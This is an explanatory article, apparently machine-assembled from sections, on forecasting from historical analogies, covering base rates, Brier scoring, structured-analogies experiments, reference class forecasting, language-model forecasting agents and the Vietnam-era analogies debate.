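# Can language models retrieve and weigh historical analogies well enough to forecast?

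## What does it mean to forecast from historical analogies?

Forecasting from historical analogies means predicting how a present situation will turn out by looking at how similar situations turned out before. People do this all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, a voter who expects a new tax proposal to die in committee usually has an earlier proposal in mind. Psychologists and forecasting researchers have studied for decades when this habit helps and what procedures might improve it. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also been testing language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as forecasters. These models were trained on more written history than any person could read, so analogy seems like a natural method for them.

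### A question and some precedents for it

In December 2026, a forecaster might ask whether the US Congress will enact a law by the end of 2028 on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Forecasters call the situation whose outcome they want to predict the *target case*. A *precedent*, or analogy, is a past case whose outcome they already know.

Congress has faced alarming new technologies before. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) reviews almost fifty years of its responses to biomedical breakthroughs, including recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing together genetic material from different organisms. In 1973 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some of the experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes, and a few cities and states later passed their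 own rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, issued safety guidelines in June 1976. Spivak and colleagues count 14 bills introduced in Congress after that, by the end of 1978, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve between 1976 and 1979. None of the bills became law.

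Spivak and colleagues' other cases ended in a variety of ways:

| Precedent | What happened in Congress | Free-standing law restricting the technology? | Restriction through a spending bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1976–1978 | 14 bills after the NIH guidelines | No | No |
| In vitro fertilisation, 1977–1982 | 32 bills mentioned it, 30 of them really about abortion | No | No |
| Cloning, 1994–1998 | Seven bills to prohibit it outright | No | Yes |
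| Embryonic stem cells, 1998–2015 | Both houses twice passed bills to expand research; the president vetoed them | No | Yes |
| Editing the human germ line, 2015 | A ban on the drug regulator considering applications | No | Yes |

Whether these cases point to yes or no depends on what counts as a law, because Congress often acts through riders, provisions that legislators attach to spending bills. A forecasting question therefore needs a rule that names in advance the source that will settle the outcome, which *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) calls a resolution rule. If the rule for the AI question accepts only a free-standing statute, none of the five precedents counts as a yes. If it also accepts riders, three do. The answer also depends on the deadline, because Congress passed nothing on in vitro fertilisation in the years to 1982 but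 in 1992 required fertility clinics to report their success rates.

A *reference class* is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as the same kind as the target case, and a *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Zero out of five does not make an AI law impossible, because five cases are a very small class. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so *s* yeses in *n* cases give (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Zero out of five becomes 1/7, or about 14%, and three out of five becomes 4/7, or about 57%. The wording of the question therefore changes the forecast by more than 40 percentage points, even before the forecaster considers any evidence about AI.

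Starting from a base rate in this way is the *outside view*. The *inside view* starts from the particulars of the target case. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrates this distinction, which he drew with Amos Tversky, with a failure of his own. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member privately estimated how long a finished draft would take, and the estimates centred on two years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished eight years later.

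Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke and does not offer it as evidence. He argues generally that the base rate from a sensible reference class gives a rough estimate, and that the forecaster should start there and adjust for what is special about the case.

For the AI law, the inside view in late 2026 consists of news. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators had a draft that would also place a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election. After the election, Londono (2026) saw an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for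 a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute. But any bill has to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation, and Londono expects that to favour a modest law.

### The four steps

Forecasting from historical analogies takes four steps: retrieve candidate precedents, judge how similar each one is to the target case, weigh them, and adjust for what is different now. The question of whether language models can "retrieve and weigh" analogies covers the first three, because the similarity judgment sets each precedent's weight. Adjustment still affects every finished forecast, and a poor adjustment can make a forecast wrong even when the precedents were well chosen and weighed.

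The textbook story suggests that *retrieving* analogies is harder than it sounds. Fox knew the history of several comparable teams but had not connected them with the forecast until Kahneman asked, so Fox's earlier estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. Knowing a precedent and thinking of it at the right moment are separate abilities. The table above also has a retrieval problem, because all five cases come from one article that covered only biomedicine. A forecaster who stopped there would never consider how governments dealt with nuclear technology or encryption.

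*Judging similarity* means deciding which resemblances matter. The first recombinant DNA bill would mainly have replaced local rules with temporary federal ones, and the Senate's AI draft would similarly override state laws. This resemblance may be only surface similarity (shared topic, place or actors). A forecaster needs structural similarity, which means that similar causes produce the outcome. According to the National Library of Medicine, no recombinant DNA law passed because Congress was split between members who wanted strong legislation and members who trusted scientists or local governments to handle the matter. If Congress is split the same way in 2027, the precedent is a close one.

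Sometimes the judgment depends on an unsettled fact about the target case. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a RAND Corporation study, matches possible kinds of AI to past technologies. Nuclear technology is the better guide if AI is dangerous and needs large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. Genetic engineering may be better if AI is dangerous but easy to obtain, and the internet may be better if AI poses little risk. Forecasters who agree on the history can therefore choose different precedents because they disagree about AI.

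*Weighing* turns the similarity judgments into a probability. Suppose the resolution rule accepts riders, and a forecaster rates each precedent's similarity to the AI case out of ten: recombinant DNA 9, cloning 4, germ-line editing 3, stem cells 2 and in vitro fertilisation 2. The ratings add up to 20, and the three cases in which Congress did impose a restriction account for 9 of those points, so the weighted forecast is 45%. Equal weights would have given 60%. Swapping the ratings for recombinant DNA and germ-line editing would raise the forecast to 75%. Weights matter only when the precedents had different outcomes, so they would change nothing under the stricter rule, where all five outcomes are no. *Structured analogies in forecasting* (Green, 2004) describes a procedure, called structured analogies, that separates these judgments from the calculation of the forecast. Experts supply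 the precedents and ratings, and an administrator derives the forecast from them.

*Adjusting* means raising or lowering the weighted probability to account for features of the present case that the precedents lack. Laboratories followed the NIH guidelines partly because they feared losing NIH money, so the government could control recombinant DNA research without a statute. No agency has that hold over the companies that build frontier AI, which is a reason to raise the probability of a law, while the threat of a veto is a reason to lower it. A forecaster who adjusts can mistakenly count one fact twice. If they rated recombinant DNA as the closest precedent because Congress was divided then and is divided now, the weights already reflect that division, and it should not lower the probability again.

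### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next fragment of a word. To do that well, it has to learn a lot about the world the text describes, and further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. It stores what it learns in billions of numerical settings, not as documents it can look up. A model asked about the recombinant DNA bills may give their history accurately or mix it with another story. If the question is about AI legislation, the model may never bring up the bills, and Fox had the same difficulty.

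A language model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training text contains nothing. Models are usually released months later. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) lists two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with a cutoff of about October 2023 and a release date of September 2024. Cutoffs can be hard to determine, and for two of Anthropic's models the paper uses a best estimate from the release notes. Training text that ended in early 2026 could cover the whole history of recombinant DNA regulation but contain nothing about the Senate talks of September 2026.

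A *forecasting agent* fills the gap. It is a language model that searches for evidence and uses other tools before it gives a probability. Most agents run in a loop, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. The model reasons about what it needs, runs a search, adds the results to its input and reasons again. Models can handle search results badly as they accumulate, so the system in that paper also keeps a running probability and a short summary of the evidence, and the model revises both at each step. The agents Wang and colleagues study choose their own searches and documents and may make up to 100 tool calls per question. For the AI law, such an agent could draw its precedents from training or search, but it would need search for the recent news.

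Many agents follow the four steps only informally. They list evidence, discuss it in prose and give a probability, but a reader cannot tell how the evidence led to that probability. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) criticises this habit and proposes a system that derives a base probability from a quantitative model, then updates it for factors specific to the situation. This is close to Kahneman's advice, except that the base probability comes from a statistical model instead of Fox's memory.

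### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.81 if the event does not happen and 0.01 if it does, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36 or 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is a convenient baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing. Wang and colleagues also convert the score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √BS), on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

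Scoring forecasts by their squared error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecast affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20% expects an error of 0.16 from forecasting 20% and 0.20 from rounding down to zero.

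*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Wang and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten probability bands, finding the gap in each band between the mean forecast and the share of events that occurred, and averaging those gaps. Calibration needs its own measure because a forecaster can be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones and still be overconfident, and anyone who weighs a probability against possible losses needs the probability itself to be right.

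Calibration alone is not enough, though. If 30 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in telling one question from another. Suppose a second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the questions, 24 of which resolve yes, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which resolve yes. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.15 compared with 0.21. The difference of 0.06 is the second forecaster's *resolution*, the extent to which a forecaster separates questions with different outcome rates. Li and colleagues use a standard formula in which the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how evenly the outcomes divide between yes and no.

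A forecaster can get a good Brier score just because the outcomes being forecast are rare. If only 5% of the questions in a test resolve yes, forecasting 5% for every question scores below 0.05, so a Brier score means little until it is compared with the score from the base rate alone. A forecaster who applies a single base rate to every question in a reference class likewise has no resolution within that class, because the forecasts don't separate the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no. Any resolution within the class has to come from judging how similar the past cases are to each question, weighing them and adjusting the forecast.

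Researchers collect these scores in two ways. A *live test* uses questions whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so no model can have seen the answers, but a score on the AI law might have to wait until the end of 2028. A *backtest* uses questions that have already resolved, posed as if at an earlier date, so researchers can score the forecasts immediately. That date has to fall after the model's training cutoff, or the model may have learned the outcome in training (*contamination*). The search tool also has to exclude pages published after that date, or they may reveal the outcome (*leakage*). Researchers can't fairly backtest a current model on the recombinant DNA bills of 1977, because accounts of how they ended have circulated for decades.

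## Do structured analogies beat unaided judgment?

In the experiment that introduced structured analogies, experts who used the procedure picked the right outcome 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts who used unaided judgment (no prescribed method). The gain is probably real, but the two groups differed in more than their method. Later tests of simpler versions on small groups found gains ranging from none to moderate. The largest trial in this area tested a short training course that included advice to look for base rates; it did not test structured analogies.

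### The procedure

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong suspected that a forecaster without a method finds one precedent that supports the forecast they already favour, then stops searching. Their working paper *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) gives the example of US officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site only with Milford Haven, a British port that had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

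The procedure has five steps:

1. The administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case and, where possible, lists its possible outcomes. Advice should come from unbiased experts, or from experts with opposing biases.
2. The administrator recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many precedents as they can, without yet considering how similar they are.
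4. Each expert lists the similarities and differences between each precedent and the target case, rates the similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the target outcome closest to the way the precedent ended.
5. The administrator applies a rule to turn these answers into a forecast.

Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast is the outcome of the precedent that the expert rated most similar. If two precedents tie, the administrator picks the outcome that the expert's precedents support most.

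One of their test cases illustrates the rule. In 2001 Alltel, an American telephone company, declined to buy the mobile business of a smaller company, CenturyTel, and then bid for all of CenturyTel at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's board resisted, so Alltel appealed directly to outside shareholders. Experts read a disguised version, with the companies renamed Expander and Localville, and chose among four outcomes: the bid fails, Expander buys only the mobile business, the bid succeeds near the offer of $43 a share, or it succeeds at a much higher price.

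Green and Armstrong reproduce a completed questionnaire for this case. The expert listed a bank takeover (rated 8) that ended like the third outcome, a merger of government agencies (4) that ended like the fourth, and a merger of facilities (3) that ended like the second. The bank takeover has the highest rating, so the forecast is that the bid succeeds near the offer price. In 2002 Alltel bought only the mobile business, which matched the precedent with the lowest rating.

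The rule uses only the top-rated precedent. In the AI law example, if riders count toward resolution, that precedent is recombinant DNA, rated 9, and the rule would forecast no, whereas weighting all five precedents gave a 45% chance of yes. The rule also produces a choice instead of a probability, which rules out computing a Brier score or checking calibration, so Green and Armstrong counted how often the chosen outcome was right.

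### The eight conflicts

The test used eight real disputes. Green and Armstrong e-mailed people on ten public mailing lists, the members of two organisations, a university political science department and 15 other experts, sending each person only the disputes that seemed to match their field. Each description was at most two pages long and came with three to six possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong disguised most of the disputes and excluded eight responses from experts who recognised one. Afterwards, five people who knew what had happened rated how well each possible outcome matched the real one, and a forecast counted as correct if it picked the outcome with the highest median rating.

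| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgment (forecasts) | Structured analogies (forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Football players demanding 55% of revenue | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee contesting the grading of her job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Manufacturer deciding on costly new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
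| Appliance maker seeking to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Two countries close to war over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses threatening to strike over pay | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

Experts who supplied two or more precedents were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who supplied one. Of the 23 forecasts by experts who had at least two precedents and direct experience of the closest one, 60% were correct. Working with colleagues did not improve accuracy.

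Experts with at least five years as conflict specialists did slightly worse than the rest, and so did experts who rated themselves more familiar with similar conflicts.

The unaided experts' 32% accuracy is very low. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compares the same 106 expert forecasts with 169 from university students, who were right 29% of the time. Before giving talks, Green and Armstrong surveyed their audiences, who expected about 45% from experts and 30% from novices. Structured analogies therefore beat a weak baseline, though unaided expert judgment is what decision makers normally rely on.

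### How much of the gain is due to the method?

Most of the gain from using structured analogies instead of unaided judgment comes from two disputes. The gain averages 14 percentage points, but it is 39 points for the football players' dispute and 42 for the dam dispute. It averages under 5 points across the other six, and unaided judgment did better by 16 points in the nurses' dispute. Green and Armstrong report a probability of 0.04 that chance alone would produce an average gain this large. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the direction they predicted, and a two-tailed test would double that probability.

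How Green and Armstrong classified the forecasts also weakens the dam result. Of the 106 "unaided" forecasts, 44 came from experts whom the researchers had asked for precedents but who could not think of any. Green and Armstrong argued that counting these as unaided favoured unaided judgment, because these experts were somewhat more accurate than the others in that group. But the working paper's counts show that all eight unaided forecasts for the dam, and all eight for the takeover, came from these experts. The dam result therefore compares experts who remembered a similar conflict with experts who tried to and failed, and who may have known less about that sort of conflict.

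A fairer comparison keeps all the experts in the groups they started in. Six of the disputes have forecasts from experts who received no method. Calculated from the published percentages and counts for those six, accuracy was about 43% among experts who were asked for precedents, including those who found none, and 32% among experts who received no method. By this estimate, the procedure still improves accuracy by about 11 percentage points, so the regrouping does not explain away the result.

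Participants were not randomly assigned to the two methods. The structured questionnaire took more work than choosing an outcome, and relatively few people returned it, so Green and Armstrong aimed most of their later e-mails at filling that group. People who complete a longer form may be more interested in the problem or know more about it. The researchers wrote that random assignment was unnecessary because they were recruiting people for their expertise, but its purpose would have been to make the two groups alike in everything except the method.

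The 60% figure deserves the least weight. It comes from 23 forecasts spread over eight disputes, and the average gives each dispute equal weight. With about three forecasts per dispute, one different answer moves the overall figure by about 4 points. The experts were also in this group because of what they could recall, so asking an ordinary expert to think of a second precedent may not produce the same accuracy. The finding is still useful because an administrator can see how many precedents an expert has offered before anyone knows the outcome, and can trust those who offer more.

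Multiple choice makes the task easier than most real forecasting because someone has already worked out the three to six ways each dispute could end, which is often the hard part. All eight cases were also conflicts between a few identifiable parties that ended in a decision. Experts get less help from questions such as how fast a technology will spread or whether Congress will pass a law.

Finally, Green and Armstrong invented the method they were testing, and they also wrote the descriptions, listed the outcomes and recruited the experts. They took precautions, most importantly fixing the top-precedent rule before testing its accuracy. They also report four alternative rules that used all 210 precedents, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. Had they chosen one of those rules at the start, the gain over unaided judgment would have been about half as large.

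### Later tests

Konstantinos Nikolopoulos has worked on most of the later tests. For *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues recruited 55 experts to forecast the results of two government programmes in an EU country. One programme offered undergraduates up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The five questions included what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop (87% did) and how many weeks it would take half of them to join the scheme (three and a half).

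Twenty experts used unaided judgment. Another twenty used "semi-structured" analogies, recalling and rating precedents but then making the final forecast themselves instead of having an administrator derive it by a rule. The average error was 95% of the true value for unaided judgment and 87% for the analogies group, a relative improvement of 8.4%. The abstract of the journal version, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (2015), gives the improvement as 5.1%.

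Even the smaller figure depends on the question about weeks. The analogies group did better on three questions and worse on two, but without that question its average error would be about 72%, compared with 65% for unaided judgment.

The same study also provides a check on how much groups of this size vary by luck. Ten other experts used the Delphi method, in which people forecast anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise. On four of the five questions, their first-round forecasts, made with unaided judgment, had a smaller average error than the forecasts of the twenty experts who used analogies. A difference of 5% or 8% between two groups of twenty is therefore very weak evidence that either method is better.

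The one large effect came from a group of five experts who met over dinner, recalled and rated precedents individually, then shared them aloud and agreed on a forecast. Their average error was 43%, less than half that of unaided judgment. Pooling gave them three or four precedents per programme, while the experts working alone had averaged about one. That fits Green and Armstrong's finding that one precedent adds little. But this was a single group, and all five members ranked as highly expert. There was also no comparison group that talked for two hours without using precedents, so the gain could have come from the discussion.

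Nikolopoulos, with Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, also tested forecasts of space exploration in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*. They gave business students a disguised description of a real mission to another planet and asked whether it would find water, whether it would take close-up images, and how fully it would meet five scientific objectives. Everyone got the first two right, so only the third question, which had five possible answers, could show a difference between the methods.

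On that question, 23% of the students (12 of 53) were right with unaided judgment and 27% (12 of 44) with semi-structured analogies, while 57% of the discussion groups (4 of 7) were right. The same class used the three methods in that order over about a week, so the students had already seen the problem when they used analogies. They spent 5 minutes on unaided judgment and 15 on analogies, and the groups had far longer. The groups also had laptops and an internet connection, and the mission had really happened, so they could have looked up the outcome. Nothing suggests that they did, but the design did not prevent this form of leakage.

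Other results from this research programme are mixed. Savio and Nikolopoulos (2009), in *Forecasting effectiveness of policy implementation strategies*, ran a pilot with people of middling expertise and found no statistical evidence that either semi-structured analogies or unaided judgment was better. In a later series of experiments for a doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2011) found that structured analogies did beat unaided judgment, and that experts did better the more support they received. But the number of precedents an expert recalled did not seem to affect accuracy, which conflicts with one of Green and Armstrong's main findings.

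Litsiou and colleagues cite a later review by Armstrong and Green, in which structured analogies reduced error by 40% on average across ten comparisons from three studies. That average is hard to reconcile with the individual results. In Green and Armstrong's own experiment, structured analogies reduced the share of wrong forecasts by 21%, and Nikolopoulos and colleagues found large gains only when people also talked to each other.

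### Structure, analogies and base rates

The case for structured analogies combines the claim that a fixed procedure improves forecasts with the claim that thinking about precedents does. Either could be true without the other. People often cite the same studies as evidence that forecasters do better when they start from a base rate, although Green and Armstrong's rule never computes one.

#### Structure

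The best evidence that structure helps comes from simulated interaction, a method that doesn't use historical analogies. People act out the parties to a conflict, and the decision they reach becomes the forecast. In the gallery occupation, for example, two players represented the government and two represented the artists' union. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) tested the method on the same eight disputes, with university students as the players. Of 105 such forecasts, 62% were right. Students using unaided judgment were right 31% of the time, as were 23 game theorists.

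Simulated interaction also beat structured analogies in seven of the eight disputes, and in the dam dispute the two were nearly equal (90% and 92%). In the takeover dispute, which almost everyone who used precedents got wrong, 40% of the simulations reached the right result. Green's plausible explanation for results like these is that the parties to a conflict act and react many times, and unaided forecasters cannot follow that in their heads. However, this evidence also comes from the method's inventor and covers the same small set of cases, and the method suits only problems with a few identifiable parties.

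The game theorists had a very structured way of thinking about conflict, but it did not improve their forecasts, which is a reason to doubt that structure helps in general. A procedure helps only if it supplies something the forecaster lacks.

The rule for turning experts' analogies into a forecast, the most mechanical part of structured analogies, adds only a little accuracy. Green and Armstrong also asked experts for their own forecasts after they had filled in the questionnaire, and 42% were right, compared with 46% when the administrator applied the rule. Experts therefore achieved most of the 14-point gain over unaided judgment without the rule. The rule helped most in the 22 cases where an expert's forecast did not match their own precedents. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas applying the rule to the same precedents would have been right 45% of the time.

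#### Analogies

The evidence that precedents help is weaker than the headline result suggests, because accuracy depended heavily on how many precedents a person could recall. Among the experts asked to use structured analogies, those who recalled none were right 34% of the time and those who recalled one were right 38% of the time. Accuracy jumped with a second precedent. Similarity ratings may start to help at that point, because two precedents can disagree and the expert then has to decide which is closer. It is equally possible that the people who can recall two precedents are those who understand that kind of dispute.

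Green and Armstrong describe an earlier experiment that tested recall without an administrator or a rule. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. People who used unaided judgment were too optimistic. Those who first thought of similar past situations were less optimistic, especially if they also described how the past cases related to the assignment, and were twice as likely to finish within the time they had predicted. Similarly, Seymour Fox did not mention other textbook teams until Kahneman asked. This is good evidence that precedents correct optimism about one's own plans, but weaker evidence that they help predict disputes between strangers, where there may be no consistent bias to correct.

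Precedents do not always improve forecasts, even when a system finds them mechanically. Green and Armstrong mention a 1993 marketing study by McIntyre, Achabal and Miller that forecast sales during promotions from similar past promotions. The forecasts were no better than an expert buyer's on the two products tested.

#### Base rates

The simplest way to make forecasters think about base rates is to reword the question, but this does not seem to make them more accurate. In the companion paper, Green and Armstrong randomly assigned 52 students either to pick the most likely outcome of each dispute or to imagine 100 similar situations and say how many would end in each way. Both groups were right 33% of the time. The students had no record of similar disputes to consult, so those who imagined 100 situations were only expressing the same hunch as a frequency.

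Reference class forecasting bases an estimate on the record of similar past projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, developed it from Kahneman and Tversky's work and describes it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The planner collects past projects of the same kind, works out how far their costs overran, and adds enough to the new estimate to cover the overruns in a chosen share of them. In 2004, the promoters of a proposed tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of about £255 million, or £320 million with an allowance for contingencies. Of 46 earlier rail projects, half had overrun by 40% or less, and four in five by 57% or less. Adding 40% to the base estimate gives £357 million and adding 57% gives £400 million, so a funder who wanted only a one-in-five risk of overspending would budget £400 million.

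Reference class forecasting counts every project in the class equally, without rating similarity. The only judgment is in deciding which projects belong in the class, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. The Edinburgh example cannot show that the method is accurate, because the city never built the line in that form. Batselier and Vanhoucke's *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016) is a better test. It uses data from real projects to compare the method with computer simulation of project risks and with forecasts that extrapolate from a project's progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and duration. Construction suits it unusually well, since planners have many similar projects to draw on, an outcome they can measure, and a known tendency to underestimate.

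In *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (2012), Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer asked private equity investors to forecast the return on a current deal and then recall comparable past deals. The investors expected clearly more from the current deal than the past ones had earned, and many lowered their forecasts after comparing them. The current deals had not yet paid out, so this shows that the initial forecasts were out of line with the investors' own experience, but not how wrong they were. The second part of the study came closer to testing accuracy. In it, a set of similar films, weighted by similarity, was a better guide to a film's box-office revenue than a single comparison.

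The largest body of evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events and received Brier scores. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) analysed four years of these tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module that took less than an hour, and the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's in every year. This is the only result here that combines random assignment, many questions and proper scoring of probabilities.

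The module taught forecasters to look for reference classes, update on news, use statistical models, review past mistakes and understand the politics of a question. The trial therefore supports structured methods in a broad sense, and base rates only as one part of them. Chang and colleagues called for research into which parts of the training helped.

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), Karvetski and colleagues ran text analysis on the explanations that forecasters wrote alongside their probabilities. The most accurate forecasters referred to comparison classes more often. They were also more likely to weigh conflicting considerations, so using base rates may be one habit of careful people rather than the cause of their accuracy. Researchers now put advice to think in frequencies into prompts for language models. If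 the student experiment is any guide, this advice will do little for a forecaster, human or machine, who has no actual cases to count.

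## How should precedents be chosen and weighed?

A forecaster should pick precedents that share the causes of the outcome being forecast, give more weight to the most similar ones, and move the estimate toward a broad base rate when there are few precedents. People seldom do this unprompted. They tend to recall cases that look like the present one, and governments have made damaging decisions on that basis. The arithmetic is simple once the forecaster has decided how similar each precedent is, but that decision is hard, and nobody has a method for it that works for every kind of question.

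### Why people recall poor precedents

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave people a puzzle about a patient with a stomach tumour that surgeons cannot remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they add up only at the tumour.

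Before trying the puzzle, participants read a story about a general attacking a fortress. The many roads to it are mined, and the mines explode under a large force but not a small one. The general splits the army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. Most participants solved the puzzle when the researchers told them to use the story (76% in one experiment, according to a summary in Davies, 2003). Without the hint, far fewer found the solution, even when the fortress story was the only one they had read or when they read it between two attempts at the puzzle. The participants could remember the story and apply it but, like Seymour Fox with the other textbook teams, did not think of it unprompted.

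Novick and Holyoak (1991) attribute failures like this to how memory works. The features people notice as they read a problem act as cues for recalling earlier problems, so a problem about a doctor, a tumour and rays will remind them of other medical cases rather than a siege.

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's work makes the distinction between surface and structural similarity more exact. Each situation can be drawn as a network, with people and objects as points and the causal relations between them as links. Two situations are similar on the surface when their points are alike, and similar in structure when their links form a similar pattern. The fortress and the tumour have no points in common, but in both cases a force must be strong when it reaches a central target and cannot travel at full strength along any one path. The match is imperfect, because the mines would destroy the army,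 whereas the rays themselves would do the damage. A precedent can differ in many such details and still be useful if it matches the current case in what causes the outcome.

*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) describes a drone manufacturer that is considering charging customers by the flight hour while keeping ownership of the drones and paying for maintenance. Managers will probably think first of printers and ink, because both businesses combine a durable product with recurring revenue. But printer makers make their profit on ink, while the drone company would have to pay for every spare part, so a manager relying on the printer precedent would wrongly expect wear and tear to raise profits. Rolls-Royce's "power by the hour" contracts for jet engines are a closer match, since the manufacturer keeps the engine, earns money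 from its use and bears the risk of a breakdown. Surface resemblance also misled GPT-4 in the paper's experiment.

Comparing several examples can help because people who study more than one may form a general rule, which is easier to apply to a new problem than any single example and may also make the examples easier to recall (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989). If features act as cues, a forecaster can also change which precedents come to mind by describing the target case differently. For example, "a bill on AI safety" brings to mind other technology bills, while "a divided Congress deciding whether federal rules should replace state ones" might bring to mind fights over car emissions or data privacy.

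### Three analogies for Vietnam

The historian Ernest May argued in 1973 that policymakers "ordinarily use history badly". According to RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?* (2021), an essay that revisits his book, their main fault is drawing simple parallels with recent events. Khong concluded in *Analogies at War* that three analogies could account for the US decision to fight in Vietnam: Korea, where American troops had stopped a communist invasion in the early 1950s; Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler's demands in 1938 but failed to prevent a war; and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 defeat that ended French rule in Vietnam.

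*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) uses Khong's account of how leaders choose analogies to explain why the Obama administration compared Afghanistan with Vietnam. In that account, leaders pick cases that superficially resemble the present one (the representativeness heuristic) and cases that come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). Psychologists found the same retrieval errors in the laboratory.

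In the summer of 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to add 100,000 soldiers to the 75,000 he was committing to South Vietnam, whose government was losing to the Viet Cong, a communist guerrilla force. George Ball, a senior State Department official, opposed the plan. "No one can assure you that we can beat the Viet Cong", he wrote in a memo on 1 July, according to ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy.

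The closest precedent for the American war in Vietnam seemed to be France's, which had ended in defeat by the same movement in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, examined the comparison in a memo, *France in Vietnam, 1954, and the U.S. in Vietnam, 1965* (1965, available from Digital History). He wrote that France had been a colonial power, unstable and divided at home, and worn down by seven years of war, while the United States was answering a request for help and 62% of Americans approved of Johnson's handling of the crisis. Bundy concluded that the cases had "superficial similarities" but were not fundamentally analogous.

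Bundy was asking the right question, but he compared the end of one war with the beginning of another. Some of France's weariness came from seven years of fighting, so it was evidence of what might happen to American opinion if the war dragged on. He also counted 320,000 American and South Vietnamese troops against at most 194,000 Viet Cong, a better ratio than the French had. But more than 300,000 North Vietnamese regulars were "in the background", and the advantage would disappear if they joined the fighting.

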